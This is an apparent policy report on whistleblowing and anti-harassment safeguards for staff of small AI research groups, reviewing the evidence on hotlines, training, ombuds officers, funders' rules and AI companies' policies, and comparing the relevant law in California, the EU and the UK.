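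People who speak up together are safer in a large group. If a company were willing to fire five of 394 signatories, each would face a risk of about 1.3%. With ten signatories, the same five dismissals would put the risk at 50%. A company would also find it hard to replace hundreds of skilled engineers at once, and its rivals would be glad to hire them. A small group has neither protection. If all eight members of a group signed a letter against their founder's plans, the founder would know each of them and might be the person whose reference they needed for their next job.

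But signing the letter may not have taken much courage. Some executives of the leading companies were themselves calling for slower development, so many signatories were probably not defying their own leaders. The signatories were also asking for an industry-wide policy. Accusing a particular manager of releasing an unsafe model is more personal, and fewer colleagues are likely to know enough to sign such an accusation.

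The letter also gave an opinion and revealed no confidential information, whereas the OpenAI dismissals three months later concerned contact with outsiders and the handling of sensitive material. A company might therefore tolerate hundreds of employees saying publicly that AI is moving too fast, yet react strongly when one of them shows an evaluator a document. The document may matter more for safety reporting, because an outsider cannot investigate a general worry. But companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that could cause harm if leaked, so a rule against sharing documents is not in itself an attempt to suppress dissent.

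It is too early to know whether the dismissals have made employees less willing to sign such letters. Counting signatures would be a poor way to measure this, because most of OpenAI's several thousand employees did not sign in July, and many of them may simply have disagreed. A fall in the number of concerns staff take to outside evaluators would be more informative, provided the evaluators had the same access as before.

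People with good prospects can also leave and speak afterwards. A researcher at Anthropic resigned with public warnings about the direction of AI, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. The three people OpenAI fired published their criticism within about a week, which would have been much riskier if the company had asked them to sign the 2024 exit terms. Kim found a senior post in AI safety before he filed his lawsuit. All of them had skills that other organisations wanted, and most had worked at well-known companies. A junior researcher whose only experience is in one founder's group would have less to show the next employer.

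## Which safeguards have been tested

No known study has tested whether any safeguard makes staff in a small AI group more likely to report safety concerns. Researchers have studied some safeguards in large companies and universities. Training managers to step in seems to help, and most company hotlines respond to reports. Formal grievance procedures may do harm in workplaces with few women managers. Paying researchers while they leave a bad supervisor looks promising, but nobody has measured its effects properly.

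| Safeguard | Pressure it could relieve | Best evidence | Could a group of ten run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Concentrated authority | Field test at about 250 large US companies | Yes, through an outside provider, but with weak anonymity |
| Manager training | Harassment | Comparison of 805 US employers over 32 years | Yes, but the founder may be the only manager |
| Grievance procedure | Harassment, concentrated authority | The same comparison, with some harmful results | Only if an outsider decides cases |
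| Ombuds officer or mediator | Harassment, concentrated authority | Complaint counts and satisfaction surveys | By sharing one with other groups |
| Outside investigator | Concentrated authority | Single cases | Yes, if the leader does not choose the investigator |
| Funding for people who leave | Dependence | One university's review of its own scheme | Only with a funder's help |
| Second supervisor, several referees | Dependence, concentrated authority | Untested | Yes |
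| Funders' reporting rules | Harassment, concentrated authority | Case counts and an audit | The funder runs them |
| Formal dissent procedure | Concentrated authority | Long use in US agencies, no known controlled test | Yes, with an outside reviewer |
| Published whistleblowing policy | Concentrated authority | Companies' own descriptions | Yes |

### Hotlines

A hotline is a telephone number, web form or email address for reporting misconduct. It lets staff bypass their boss, because the report can go to a lawyer, an auditor or a board member.

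Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested whether hotlines work by sending four made-up enquiries to each of nearly 250 large listed US companies, two about financial matters and two about harassment and discrimination. Each enquiry asked for advice, so a reply would show that someone had read it. He also called the telephone lines and followed the web links.

One in five companies had at least one fault that hindered reporting, such as a disconnected line or a broken link. An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes a company whose address for anonymous reports accepted only messages from employees' work accounts. At another, the woman who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offered to take an anonymous report. The true rate of faults is probably higher, since Soltes could not test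 the lines of 19 companies and left out smaller firms, which are less likely to have a compliance department.

About 90% of companies replied to enquiries within two weeks, and they were as responsive on harassment and discrimination as on financial matters. This is evidence against the view that companies set up hotlines only to protect themselves in court. But their advice was inconsistent. In one enquiry, a city council member who might influence planning decisions had asked to use the company's car park for his child's school. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for more details, about half approved and half refused. A concern about an AI model's odd behaviour is harder to judge than a parking request, so answers to it would probably vary at least as much.

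Soltes could not see what happened after a real report. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found more than seven hotline calls over two years that could have exposed a theft scheme earlier. The company lost more than $100,000, but a proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. But The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a hotline tip at the chemical company Chemours that led its chief executive and chief financial officer to leave. The company said its internal review had found no material misstatement of its accounts.

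Anonymity makes reporting safer but can make a report less convincing. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced members of company audit committees assessed an allegation against executives. The Journal of Accountancy reports that they found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend money investigating them, and that a study of 84 audit executives had similar results.

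In the simple model of speaking up, anonymity may not encourage reporting if it also makes reports less likely to be heeded. Suppose a report has a 0.4 chance of being heeded (p), being heeded is worth 10 (V), and the person has a 0.5 chance of facing retaliation (q) and losing 12. The person stays silent because the expected benefit is 4 and the expected loss is 6. If anonymity cuts the chance of retaliation to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 2.4 and the person speaks. But if anonymity also halves the chance that the report is heeded, the expected benefit falls to 2 and the person stays silent.

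More than 90% of the companies in Soltes's study paid an outside firm to run their hotline, and a group of ten could do the same. But in such a small group, the founder could often guess who had made a report. The firm would also have to send reports to a board member or funder, because a hotline that forwards them to the founder doesn't let staff bypass him.

### Training and grievance procedures

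*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) tracked the share of women in management at 805 private US employers from 1971 to 2002, before and after each employer introduced a programme. Harassment often makes women leave their jobs, so a programme that reduces harassment should increase that share. The measure is indirect, but counting complaints would be worse, because good training can increase complaints by helping people recognise harassment.

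Their later article, *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (2020), gives the size of the changes in relative terms, so a 5% fall would reduce a 20% share to 19%.

- Manager training, which teaches managers to spot early signs of trouble and step in, was followed by rises of more than 6% for white women, 5% for African American and Asian American women, and 2% for Latina women.
- Training for all employees, which usually lists forbidden behaviour, was followed by a fall of more than 5% for white women and no clear change for the others.
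- Formal grievance procedures, in the companies with the fewest women managers, were followed by falls of 14% for African American women and 10% for Latina and Asian American women.

Dobbin and Kalev argue that training which treats men as likely offenders makes them defensive, whereas manager training treats them as people who can help. They blame the failure of grievance procedures mainly on retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, two-thirds of the women who had reported harassment suffered retaliation. Many companies also demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some keep the verdict secret even from the woman who complained, so she may win her case but conclude that she lost because the harasser is still at work.

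The article overstates the evidence on grievance procedures when it calls the usual programmes "managerial snake oil". Across all workplaces, only the fall among Asian American women was statistically significant, and in workplaces with the most women managers, the share of Hispanic women rose. The researchers controlled for many other policies, but a company may set up a grievance procedure because harassment has just become worse, which could make the procedure look harmful.

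The study still gives small AI groups reason for caution. Many are mostly male, and grievance procedures had the worst results in workplaces with few women managers. Dobbin and Kalev also found that manager training did not make grievance procedures work better. However, the employers in their study generally had at least 50 or 100 workers. In a group of ten, the founder may be the only manager, and training him to intervene is of little use if he is the harasser.

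Bystander training teaches everyone to step in, so it does not rely on the founder. Dobbin and Kalev cite a pilot study in which, four months after such training, US Army trainees were more likely to say they had intervened to stop sexual assault or stalking. *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault* evaluated a 90-minute session for field staff at a US state agency. Trainees knew more about prevention than a control group and felt more confident about it, and these gains lasted several months. The session had a smaller effect on what they intended to do.

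A group of ten could easily spare 90 minutes for training. But confidence is a poor guide to behaviour, as the job interview experiment showed when the women did not confront the interviewer. None of these studies examined whether training made people more willing to challenge research.

### Ombuds officers, mediators and outside investigators

An ombuds officer is a neutral person outside the chain of command who hears complaints in confidence and helps people decide what to do. The officer doesn't hold hearings or give verdicts. This suits people who aren't sure whether an incident was serious enough to report. That uncertainty was the most common barrier to reporting in both the German and the Uni4Equity surveys.

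MIT opened an ombuds office in 1973, and by the early 1980s it was receiving 500 complaints a year, according to Dobbin and Kalev. More than 90% of the people who came wanted an informal, confidential process, and 75% feared that a formal complaint would bring reprisals or rejection. These figures show that people will use such an office, but they don't show whether harassment fell.

Mediation is slightly more formal, because the mediator tells the accused about the complaint and looks for a solution both sides accept. At the US Postal Service, at least 60% of participants were satisfied with the outcome and more than 90% with the mediator's impartiality. Formal complaints of discrimination and harassment fell by more than 30% over four years. Mediators may have settled disputes early, or people may have taken the same problems to a different office. The satisfaction survey did not separate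 accusers from the accused, so one side could have been much happier than the other.

About 13% of US companies have an ombuds office. A group of ten could not justify employing an officer, but several groups could share one or subscribe to an online service. Some of these services send employers only complaint totals, which protects people in a large company. In a group of ten, the founder may be able to identify everyone involved from a report of "one complaint about a manager". A mediator also can't settle whether a benchmark is contaminated, so a technical dispute would need someone who understands the research.

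Outside investigators have been used in individual cases, but no known study compares them with internal ones. The Sanger Institute, a UK genomics centre, commissioned an independent investigation of a whistleblowing complaint. According to the institute's *Result of independent investigation into whistleblowing allegations released*, the investigator did not uphold allegations of bullying, gender discrimination or misuse of funding, but did find failures in how the institute managed people. The institute's director apologised for these failures.

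The institute published the executive summary and recommendations, with redactions, so outsiders can judge more of the process than they can at the Alan Turing Institute, whose chair did not name the investigator. Publication also helps leaders when an investigator clears them, because people are more likely to believe a finding they can read. A small group could hire an investigator for one serious case, but staff will doubt the result if the founder chooses the investigator.

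### Funding for people who leave

Since spring 2021, MIT has guaranteed up to one semester of funding to doctoral students who want to leave an unhealthy relationship with an adviser. MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support* describes how it works. A student goes to a coordinator in her department, or to one in a central office if she doesn't trust the department. She does not have to prove anything, and the funding implies no fault on either side. The department should arrange the money within two weeks, and it supports her while she looks for a new group. Her old adviser can ask her to spend time handing over her work, but normally no more than 15 hours a week for four weeks. The coordinator can also help her find other people to write references.

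The scheme reduces dependence more directly than a hotline does. In the simple model, it lowers L, the loss from retaliation, by protecting the student's income and perhaps some of her references. A student who knows she can leave may also find it easier to stay and object.

MIT's *Guaranteed Transitional Support Program* (2023), which describes the university's own review, reports that every department had appointed a coordinator and that feedback was overwhelmingly positive. About half of the moves between advisers involved financial support, and all the students needed advice on how to make the change. Most departments offered some help before 2021, but many students did not know about it.

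The review does not establish whether students now complain earlier, suffer less retaliation or finish their degrees more often. A comparison with earlier years would be difficult because MIT was not keeping detailed records of adviser changes, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *MIT Offers Financial Lifeline to Graduate Students Seeking Escape From Toxic Advisers*. The review recommended central tracking, which could reveal that several students had left the same adviser even if none had complained formally.

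A similar scheme for AI research fellows need not cost much. Four months of support at $2,500 a month is $10,000. If 5% of a funder's 100 fellows used it each year, the funder would pay $50,000, or $500 per fellow. A group of ten that ran its own scheme would pay nothing in most years, but might then owe $10,000 to someone who had just fallen out with the founder, so a funder should hold the money. The funder would also have to help the fellow find another host, since a small group has no other department to move to.

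#### Second supervisors and several referees

To prevent retaliation, MIT's review suggests assigning an additional thesis adviser, finding alternative referees and monitoring future letters of recommendation. These ideas are untested. No known study shows that people with two supervisors raise more concerns or suffer less retaliation.

Giving each researcher a second supervisor is still a reasonable idea. Someone else who knows her work can give her an informed reference and hear a technical objection that the first supervisor has dismissed. The second supervisor needs some independence, because if the founder also controls his job, the researcher still depends on one person. A group of ten could ask a researcher at another organisation to meet each fellow once a month, at very little cost. Alternative referees cannot remove the risk completely, since an employer may still wonder why a fellow's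 main supervisor did not write for her.

### Funders' rules

A funder can put pressure on a leader whom nobody inside the group can challenge. Under its *Bullying, harassment, abuse and harm policy*, the UK health research charity Wellcome requires organisations to tell it when they open a formal investigation into someone linked to one of its grants. They should finish the investigation, including any appeal, within a year. If the allegation is upheld, Wellcome can remove the person from a grant, stop them from supervising PhD students, or restrict future applications. It can also penalise an organisation that fails to respond promptly and objectively to a complaint.

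The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires institutions to notify it within 30 days of removing or disciplining a senior scientist on a grant over harassment, bullying, retaliation or a hostile workplace. NIH (2026) repeated this requirement in March. The National Science Foundation, which funds most other fields of US science, introduced a similar rule on harassment in 2018. UKRI, the UK public research funder, requires organisations to report allegations they have upheld, as set out in *Preventing bullying and harassment in research and innovation*.

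When a rule applies only after a finding or a punishment, an institution that never investigates has nothing to report, so the rule may discourage investigations. Wellcome's rule reduces this problem slightly because it applies once an investigation opens. US law has closed another gap by requiring institutions with NIH grants, from the 2026 fiscal year, to complete an investigation even if the accused scientist leaves, according to the U.S. Code's *Grant recipient requirements regarding harassment investigation and reporting*.

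The best figures come from an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *The National Institutes of Health Generally Implemented the Safe Workplace Federal Reporting* (2025). The auditors counted 830 distinct cases with a named scientist between January 2018 and May 2024. Individuals reported 699 of them, or 84%. Institutions reported 60 cases before the 30-day rule took effect in July 2022, about 1.1 a month, and 71 in the 22 months afterwards, about 3.2 a month. The rule probably contributed to the rise, although NIH had also made reporting easier and widened the kinds of behaviour it asked about.

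The auditors examined 37 cases in detail. Institutions had substantiated the allegations in 24 of them, and NIH had acted on these. In four of the 15 cases under the new rule, the institution had reported late and NIH had done nothing about the delay. The auditors did not choose the 37 cases at random, so these proportions may not hold for other cases.

The Scientist's *Sexual Harassment Complaints in Academia Are Up Since 2018* reports an earlier count of 75 investigators removed from grants after more than 300 complaints. Before 2018, no principal investigator had lost an NIH grant over sexual harassment. No one has tested whether the threat of removal reduces harassment or makes junior staff more willing to speak up.

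Neither Wellcome nor UKRI investigates complaints itself. Wellcome normally refers them to the employer, as UKRI did with the anonymous complaint about the Alan Turing Institute. A university can give the complaint to someone other than the accused scientist, but in a group of ten the accused may be the employer. A funder of small AI groups would therefore need its own independent investigator.

A funder's safeguard would need to protect the staff's jobs. If a funder punishes a leader by cancelling the group's only grant, everyone in the group has a reason to keep quiet about the leader's conduct. Wellcome tries to prevent this by moving the grant to another investigator or continuing support for up to 12 months, where appropriate.

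### Formal dissent procedures

Funders' rules mostly concern how leaders treat people. A formal dissent procedure lets people raise disagreements about the work without accusing a colleague of misconduct.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can submit a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with an agency position on safety or another part of its mission. Three people review it, including one the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

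NASA strengthened its process for handling disputes after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Investigators found that managers had not pursued engineers' requests for images of possible damage to the shuttle. Under the process, the two sides of a dispute write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management.

These procedures let a dissenter reach someone above her boss, but they do not hide her identity, so she still risks reprisal. No known controlled study shows whether either procedure improves decisions or increases dissent. Counting cases would not answer the question, because a low number could mean either that people agree or that they are afraid to dissent.

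A small AI group could use a one-page version. Suppose a researcher thinks that test questions have leaked into a model's training data and the founder disagrees. The two of them write down what they both accept, what each thinks happened, and which test would settle the disagreement. A group of ten has no next level of management, so a technically qualified outsider would have to review the page before publication. This would also help a researcher who has only weak evidence, because the two would then discuss what to check next. The idea is untested in AI groups.

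### What AI companies promise

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared AI companies' own answers to questions about whistleblowing. Four companies answered in detail, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | No | Code of conduct, with other policies internal | No |
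| Covers safety concerns that break no specific policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
| Protection for reports to outsiders | Broad | Broad | Broad | Regulators only |

All four companies said the people who handle reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Nobody has tested these answers the way Soltes tested hotlines. xAI's policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. If the same policy applied when Devin Kim worked there, it might not have covered his warnings that Grok could help people make weapons.

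Asked about reports to outsiders, OpenAI chose the option for broad protection, which included journalists and civil society groups, but added a note that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, likewise protects reports to outside authorities, such as regulators, police and legislators. It does not mention independent evaluators, and it treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. The disputed dismissals of October 2026 were partly about the boundary between protected reports and unauthorised disclosure.

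The policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. It may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, including harassment cases. These specific timelines are an improvement on November, when the company said it had none. A safety concern gets a review, which the policy distinguishes from a formal investigation. Compliance staff consult experts and may take the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. They can also close it if they conclude that the right people are making the decision.

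This difference is reasonable because competent people often disagree about AI risks without anyone having done wrong. But a review of who made a decision may not establish whether the decision was safe, so a researcher who thinks the decision-makers are mistaken could go through the whole process without getting an independent answer to her technical question.

Staff also need to know that a policy exists. In July 2025 a coalition of whistleblowing groups, AI safety organisations and scholars called on AI companies to publish their policies first, and then figures on how well their reporting systems work. Many insiders the organisers interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using official channels. The organisers did not choose these people at random, so the interviews do not show how widespread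 the problem is.

AIWI, which led the campaign, has since designed an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, but no results are known. It could provide better evidence than a few interviews, though self-selection may again distort the answers.

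Universities also have policies that few people use. *Integration of gender-transformative interventions into health professional education reform* describes Stellenbosch University in South Africa, whose policy required a committee to handle sexual harassment. An assessment found that many managers had not heard of the policy and that busy committee members had trouble scheduling training on it. A research group of ten can at least make sure everyone has read its policy, which should name a contact whom the founder cannot dismiss.

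### False complaints, fairness and cost

Easier reporting may bring more false or malicious complaints. OpenAI's policy addresses this by protecting people who reasonably believe what they report, but not those who knowingly make false reports. Punishing everyone whose report turns out to be wrong would silence researchers whose evidence is still weak.

MIT's scheme also limits the damage from false complaints, because the university does not have to decide who is at fault. If a student lies, MIT may spend a semester's funding and the adviser loses a student, but nobody declares the adviser guilty. Tracking departures could still be unfair to advisers with many students. If 10% of every adviser's students leave each year for ordinary reasons, an adviser with 20 students will lose two a year, while one with four will lose one every two or three years. A department should therefore compare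 rates and ask why students left before drawing conclusions.

Fairness matters more when someone could lose a job or a grant over a complaint. The accused needs to know the allegation and have time to answer it, which may reveal who complained. An ombuds officer can keep a conversation secret because the officer doesn't punish anyone, but a funder that acted on secret complaints would repeat the unfairness the accused faced in the Nonlinear case. Wellcome says it reserves judgement until an investigation ends, and it does not tell the experts who review grant applications about the allegation. But it may delay an award, so a long investigation can hurt someone who turns out to be innocent.

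Small groups could not afford all these safeguards on their own. Suppose an ombuds officer costs $100,000 a year. A group of ten would pay $10,000 per person, but 20 such groups sharing the officer would pay $500 per person. The shared officer would also serve 200 people, which would make it easier to notice repeated complaints about a leader who moves between groups and to report general problems without identifying anyone.

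## What the law protects in a small AI group

In a small AI group, the law usually protects a complaint of harassment better than a warning that a safety result is wrong. California bans harassment even in a workplace with one employee, but its general whistleblower statute protects only employees, and mainly when they report something illegal. The state's AI law, SB 53, protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but it applies only to developers of the largest models. UK law protects some such warnings at employers of any size, and EU law protects more kinds of worker. As of early December 2026, the US Congress is not known to have passed any whistleblower law for AI.

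| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Smallest employer covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | Employees | Violations of law, unsafe working conditions | One employee |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious AI risks | Catastrophic risks, violations of the act | Any size, if it trains a very large model |
| California's harassment law | Employees, contractors, unpaid interns, volunteers | Harassment over sex, race and similar characteristics | One employee or contractor |
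| US federal discrimination law | Employees | Similar harassment | 15 employees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, self-employed people, trainees, volunteers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Any size, but only employers with 50 workers need an internal channel |
| UK whistleblowing law | Employees and some other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, sexual harassment | Any size |

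### California's whistleblower laws

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers private and public employers of every size. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the official workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, explains that employees can report a suspected violation to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. They need only reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking the law, and they can also refuse to take part in something illegal. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a law firm's guide, adds that the statute covers reports made as part of the job, which matters to safety researchers because they are employed to find problems.

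But the statute protects few warnings about dangers that break no law. Although employees can report unsafe conditions in their own workplace, a model that might help a stranger build a weapon is not a workplace hazard. An honest mistake in a safety paper also doesn't normally break any law.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, partly fills this gap. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act sets no minimum number of staff, but the computing threshold excludes almost every small group, because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. In January 2026, Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only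 two developers publicly known to have crossed the threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

Within these companies, SB 53 lets "covered employees" report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term might cover a few people on a safety team or, on a broad reading, everyone who works on information security. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem.

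A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An employee who sees a small chance of 1,000 deaths could perhaps report a catastrophic risk, if a court considered the chance material, but one who expects 49 deaths and no injuries could not. Few employees could confidently make this judgment before deciding whether to speak.

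Any employee of a frontier developer, covered or not, can use the general statute to report violations of SB 53. These include materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Employees at OpenAI can therefore report some misleading safety claims that would not break any AI law at a small research group.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies could probably work out who had reported, especially if few employees have access. It also points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable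 cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear might therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

If a covered employee sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of $500 million, so damages from a lawsuit are more likely to deter a large company.

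SB 53 does not protect contractors, although an earlier draft covered contractors of large developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Many companies use contractors to test whether models are dangerous. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, which could provide the first official figures on how often staff use the law.

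*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks for frontier AI. New York's general whistleblower law is already broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without identifying a violation. A researcher in a small New York group may therefore have protection that she would lack in California.

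### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and independent contractors across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to a committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It was still in committee in July 2026 (PolicySoup, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*).

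Supporters have also tried to pass its protections through other bills. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft of a much larger AI bill from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. A new Congress with a Democratic majority takes office in January 2027, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

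The bill would cover reports of violations of federal law related to AI, as well as substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It has no 50-death threshold. An employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back and receive double her lost pay. Employees could not lose these rights through a contract.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps, two of which matter a great deal to small groups. Researchers at an independent organisation that tests a large company's model might have no protection against that company, because they do not work for it. The bill also leaves out immigration status, so a foreign researcher might have to leave the country years before she wins her case. Gitau and colleagues propose up to two years of renewable permission to stay and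 work for someone who makes a credible case that retaliation has put her visa at risk.

### Whistleblowing in Europe and the UK

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects self-employed people, volunteers and paid or unpaid trainees as well as employees. It also protects a whistleblower's relatives if they could face retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, even though spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

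The EU Whistleblower Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. A 12-person group in Berlin would not have to, but its staff could still report to a public authority and be protected against retaliation. The directive also protects public disclosures in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Before then, people could report breaches through an anonymous tool that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, opened in November 2025. They had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection, unless the same conduct also broke a law the directive already covered. The directive protects only reports of breaches, and the AI Act largely exempts models and systems built solely for scientific research, so a research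 group's mistaken evaluation may not count as a breach.

UK whistleblowing law, introduced by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, covers employers of any size. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is being broken. Workers can report to their employer or to an official body responsible for the matter. They can also go to others, such as journalists, if they meet stricter conditions.

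The danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of helping to cause a disaster might therefore struggle to qualify for protection, however bad the disaster would be. She would have a better case if the system were already giving patients dangerous advice.

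### Harassment and secrecy

US federal law on sex and race discrimination, including harassment, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, which leaves out many small AI groups. California's ban on harassment covers all employers. It also protects independent contractors, unpaid interns and volunteers, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth. California's rules on other kinds of discrimination generally apply only to employers with at least five employees. According to CalChamber, the state's law exempts religious associations and some nonprofits. This exemption is for religious organisations, so it would not cover an ordinary research charity.

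In California, an employer is automatically liable for harassment by a supervisor, who can also be personally liable. Someone harassed by the director therefore doesn't have to prove that the board knew. For harassment by a co-worker, the employer is liable only if it knew or should have known and failed to take immediate and appropriate action, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Sexual Harassment Fact Sheet* (2020).

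These laws don't cover much of the behaviour that researchers call abusive supervision. Under them, harassment has to be connected with a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or religion. A director who screams at everyone equally may not break any harassment law in California, and the UK has no general law against workplace bullying.

The US Speak Out Act of 2022 bars courts from enforcing a non-disclosure or non-disparagement clause in a sexual harassment or assault dispute if the person signed it before the dispute arose. People can still agree to confidentiality in a later settlement. The act doesn't protect someone who wants to discuss a flawed safety test, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's former exit agreements from silencing technical criticism.

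Since August 2025, universities in England have been unable to use confidentiality agreements to stop staff, students and visiting speakers from talking about harassment, sexual misconduct or bullying. Since April 2026, sexual harassment has been on the list of things workers can report under UK whistleblowing law. Many harassment complaints probably qualified before, as reports of a breach of a legal duty, but workers no longer need to argue this.

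### A fellow in Berkeley

Suppose a research fellow receives a monthly stipend from a 12-person nonprofit in Berkeley. The director keeps making sexual advances and hints that her fellowship depends on her response. The fellow also believes one of the group's published safety evaluations is wrong. According to the evaluation, a model refuses to help with biological weapons, but the model gave detailed help when she reran the tests.

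Federal harassment law does not apply because the nonprofit has fewer than 15 employees, but California's law covers her whether she is an employee, a contractor, an unpaid intern or a volunteer. She can complain to the California Civil Rights Department, which investigates as a neutral party and tries to help the two sides settle. She can also ask for a notice that allows her to sue, according to the department's *Sexual Harassment* (2023). She might still have to argue about which category she belongs to. In March 2026, a California appeal court reversed a lower court and decided that a student might count as an unpaid intern, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Are Unpaid Student Interns Protected From Sexual Harassment*.

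Her warning about the evaluation has much less protection. SB 53 doesn't apply, because the nonprofit has never trained a frontier model. The general statute applies only if she is an employee and has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law. She probably has no claim if the director made an honest mistake, but she could report suspected fraud if he knew the result was false and used it to raise money. Early on, she may not know which happened, and asking him could put her fellowship at risk.

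If the group has a federal grant, she might be protected even if the evaluation broke no law. Gitau and colleagues point to a law that protects employees of organisations with federal grants who report wrongdoing, including substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The law would not cover employees of a group funded entirely by private donors.

The nonprofit cannot settle her status by calling her a fellow or a contractor. California's Labor Code generally treats someone paid for services as an employee unless the hirer can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A fellow who does research for a research organisation would often count as an employee under this test. But some professions are exempt, and the nonprofit might argue that the stipend supports her training rather than paying for work. An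 unpaid volunteer would have a much weaker case for employee status.

If she is an employee, the law also protects her when she complains about unpaid wages. It presumes that retaliation within 90 days of the complaint is unlawful unless the employer shows otherwise, and the penalty can reach $10,000 per violation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. This protects a demand for money she is legally owed, but not a complaint that a lawful stipend is too low.

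Suppose she raises both the harassment and the evaluation, and the director ends her fellowship a week later. He has an incentive to blame a scientific disagreement, because the law gives her little protection if that was the reason. If she is an employee and the harassment complaint contributed to his decision, he would need strong evidence that he would have ended the fellowship anyway. If he instead waits three months and lets the fellowship expire, she may struggle to show that he would otherwise have renewed it.

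### The same fellow in London

At a 12-person charity in London, her protection would depend more on her employment status. UK whistleblowing law covers employees and many others who have a contract to do work personally, but generally excludes volunteers and people who are genuinely in business for themselves. She would probably count as a worker if she received a stipend in return for set research duties, but probably not if the charity only reimbursed her travel costs and she had no duty to turn up. The Equality Act, which covers harassment, also applies to employers of any size but usually excludes volunteers.

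If she is a worker, she can report the harassment to the trustees as a whistleblower. Her warning about the evaluation may also be protected if she reasonably believes the error is likely to harm someone's health or safety, even if the director made an honest mistake. Finding that the charity had inflated a mathematics test score would not normally be enough.

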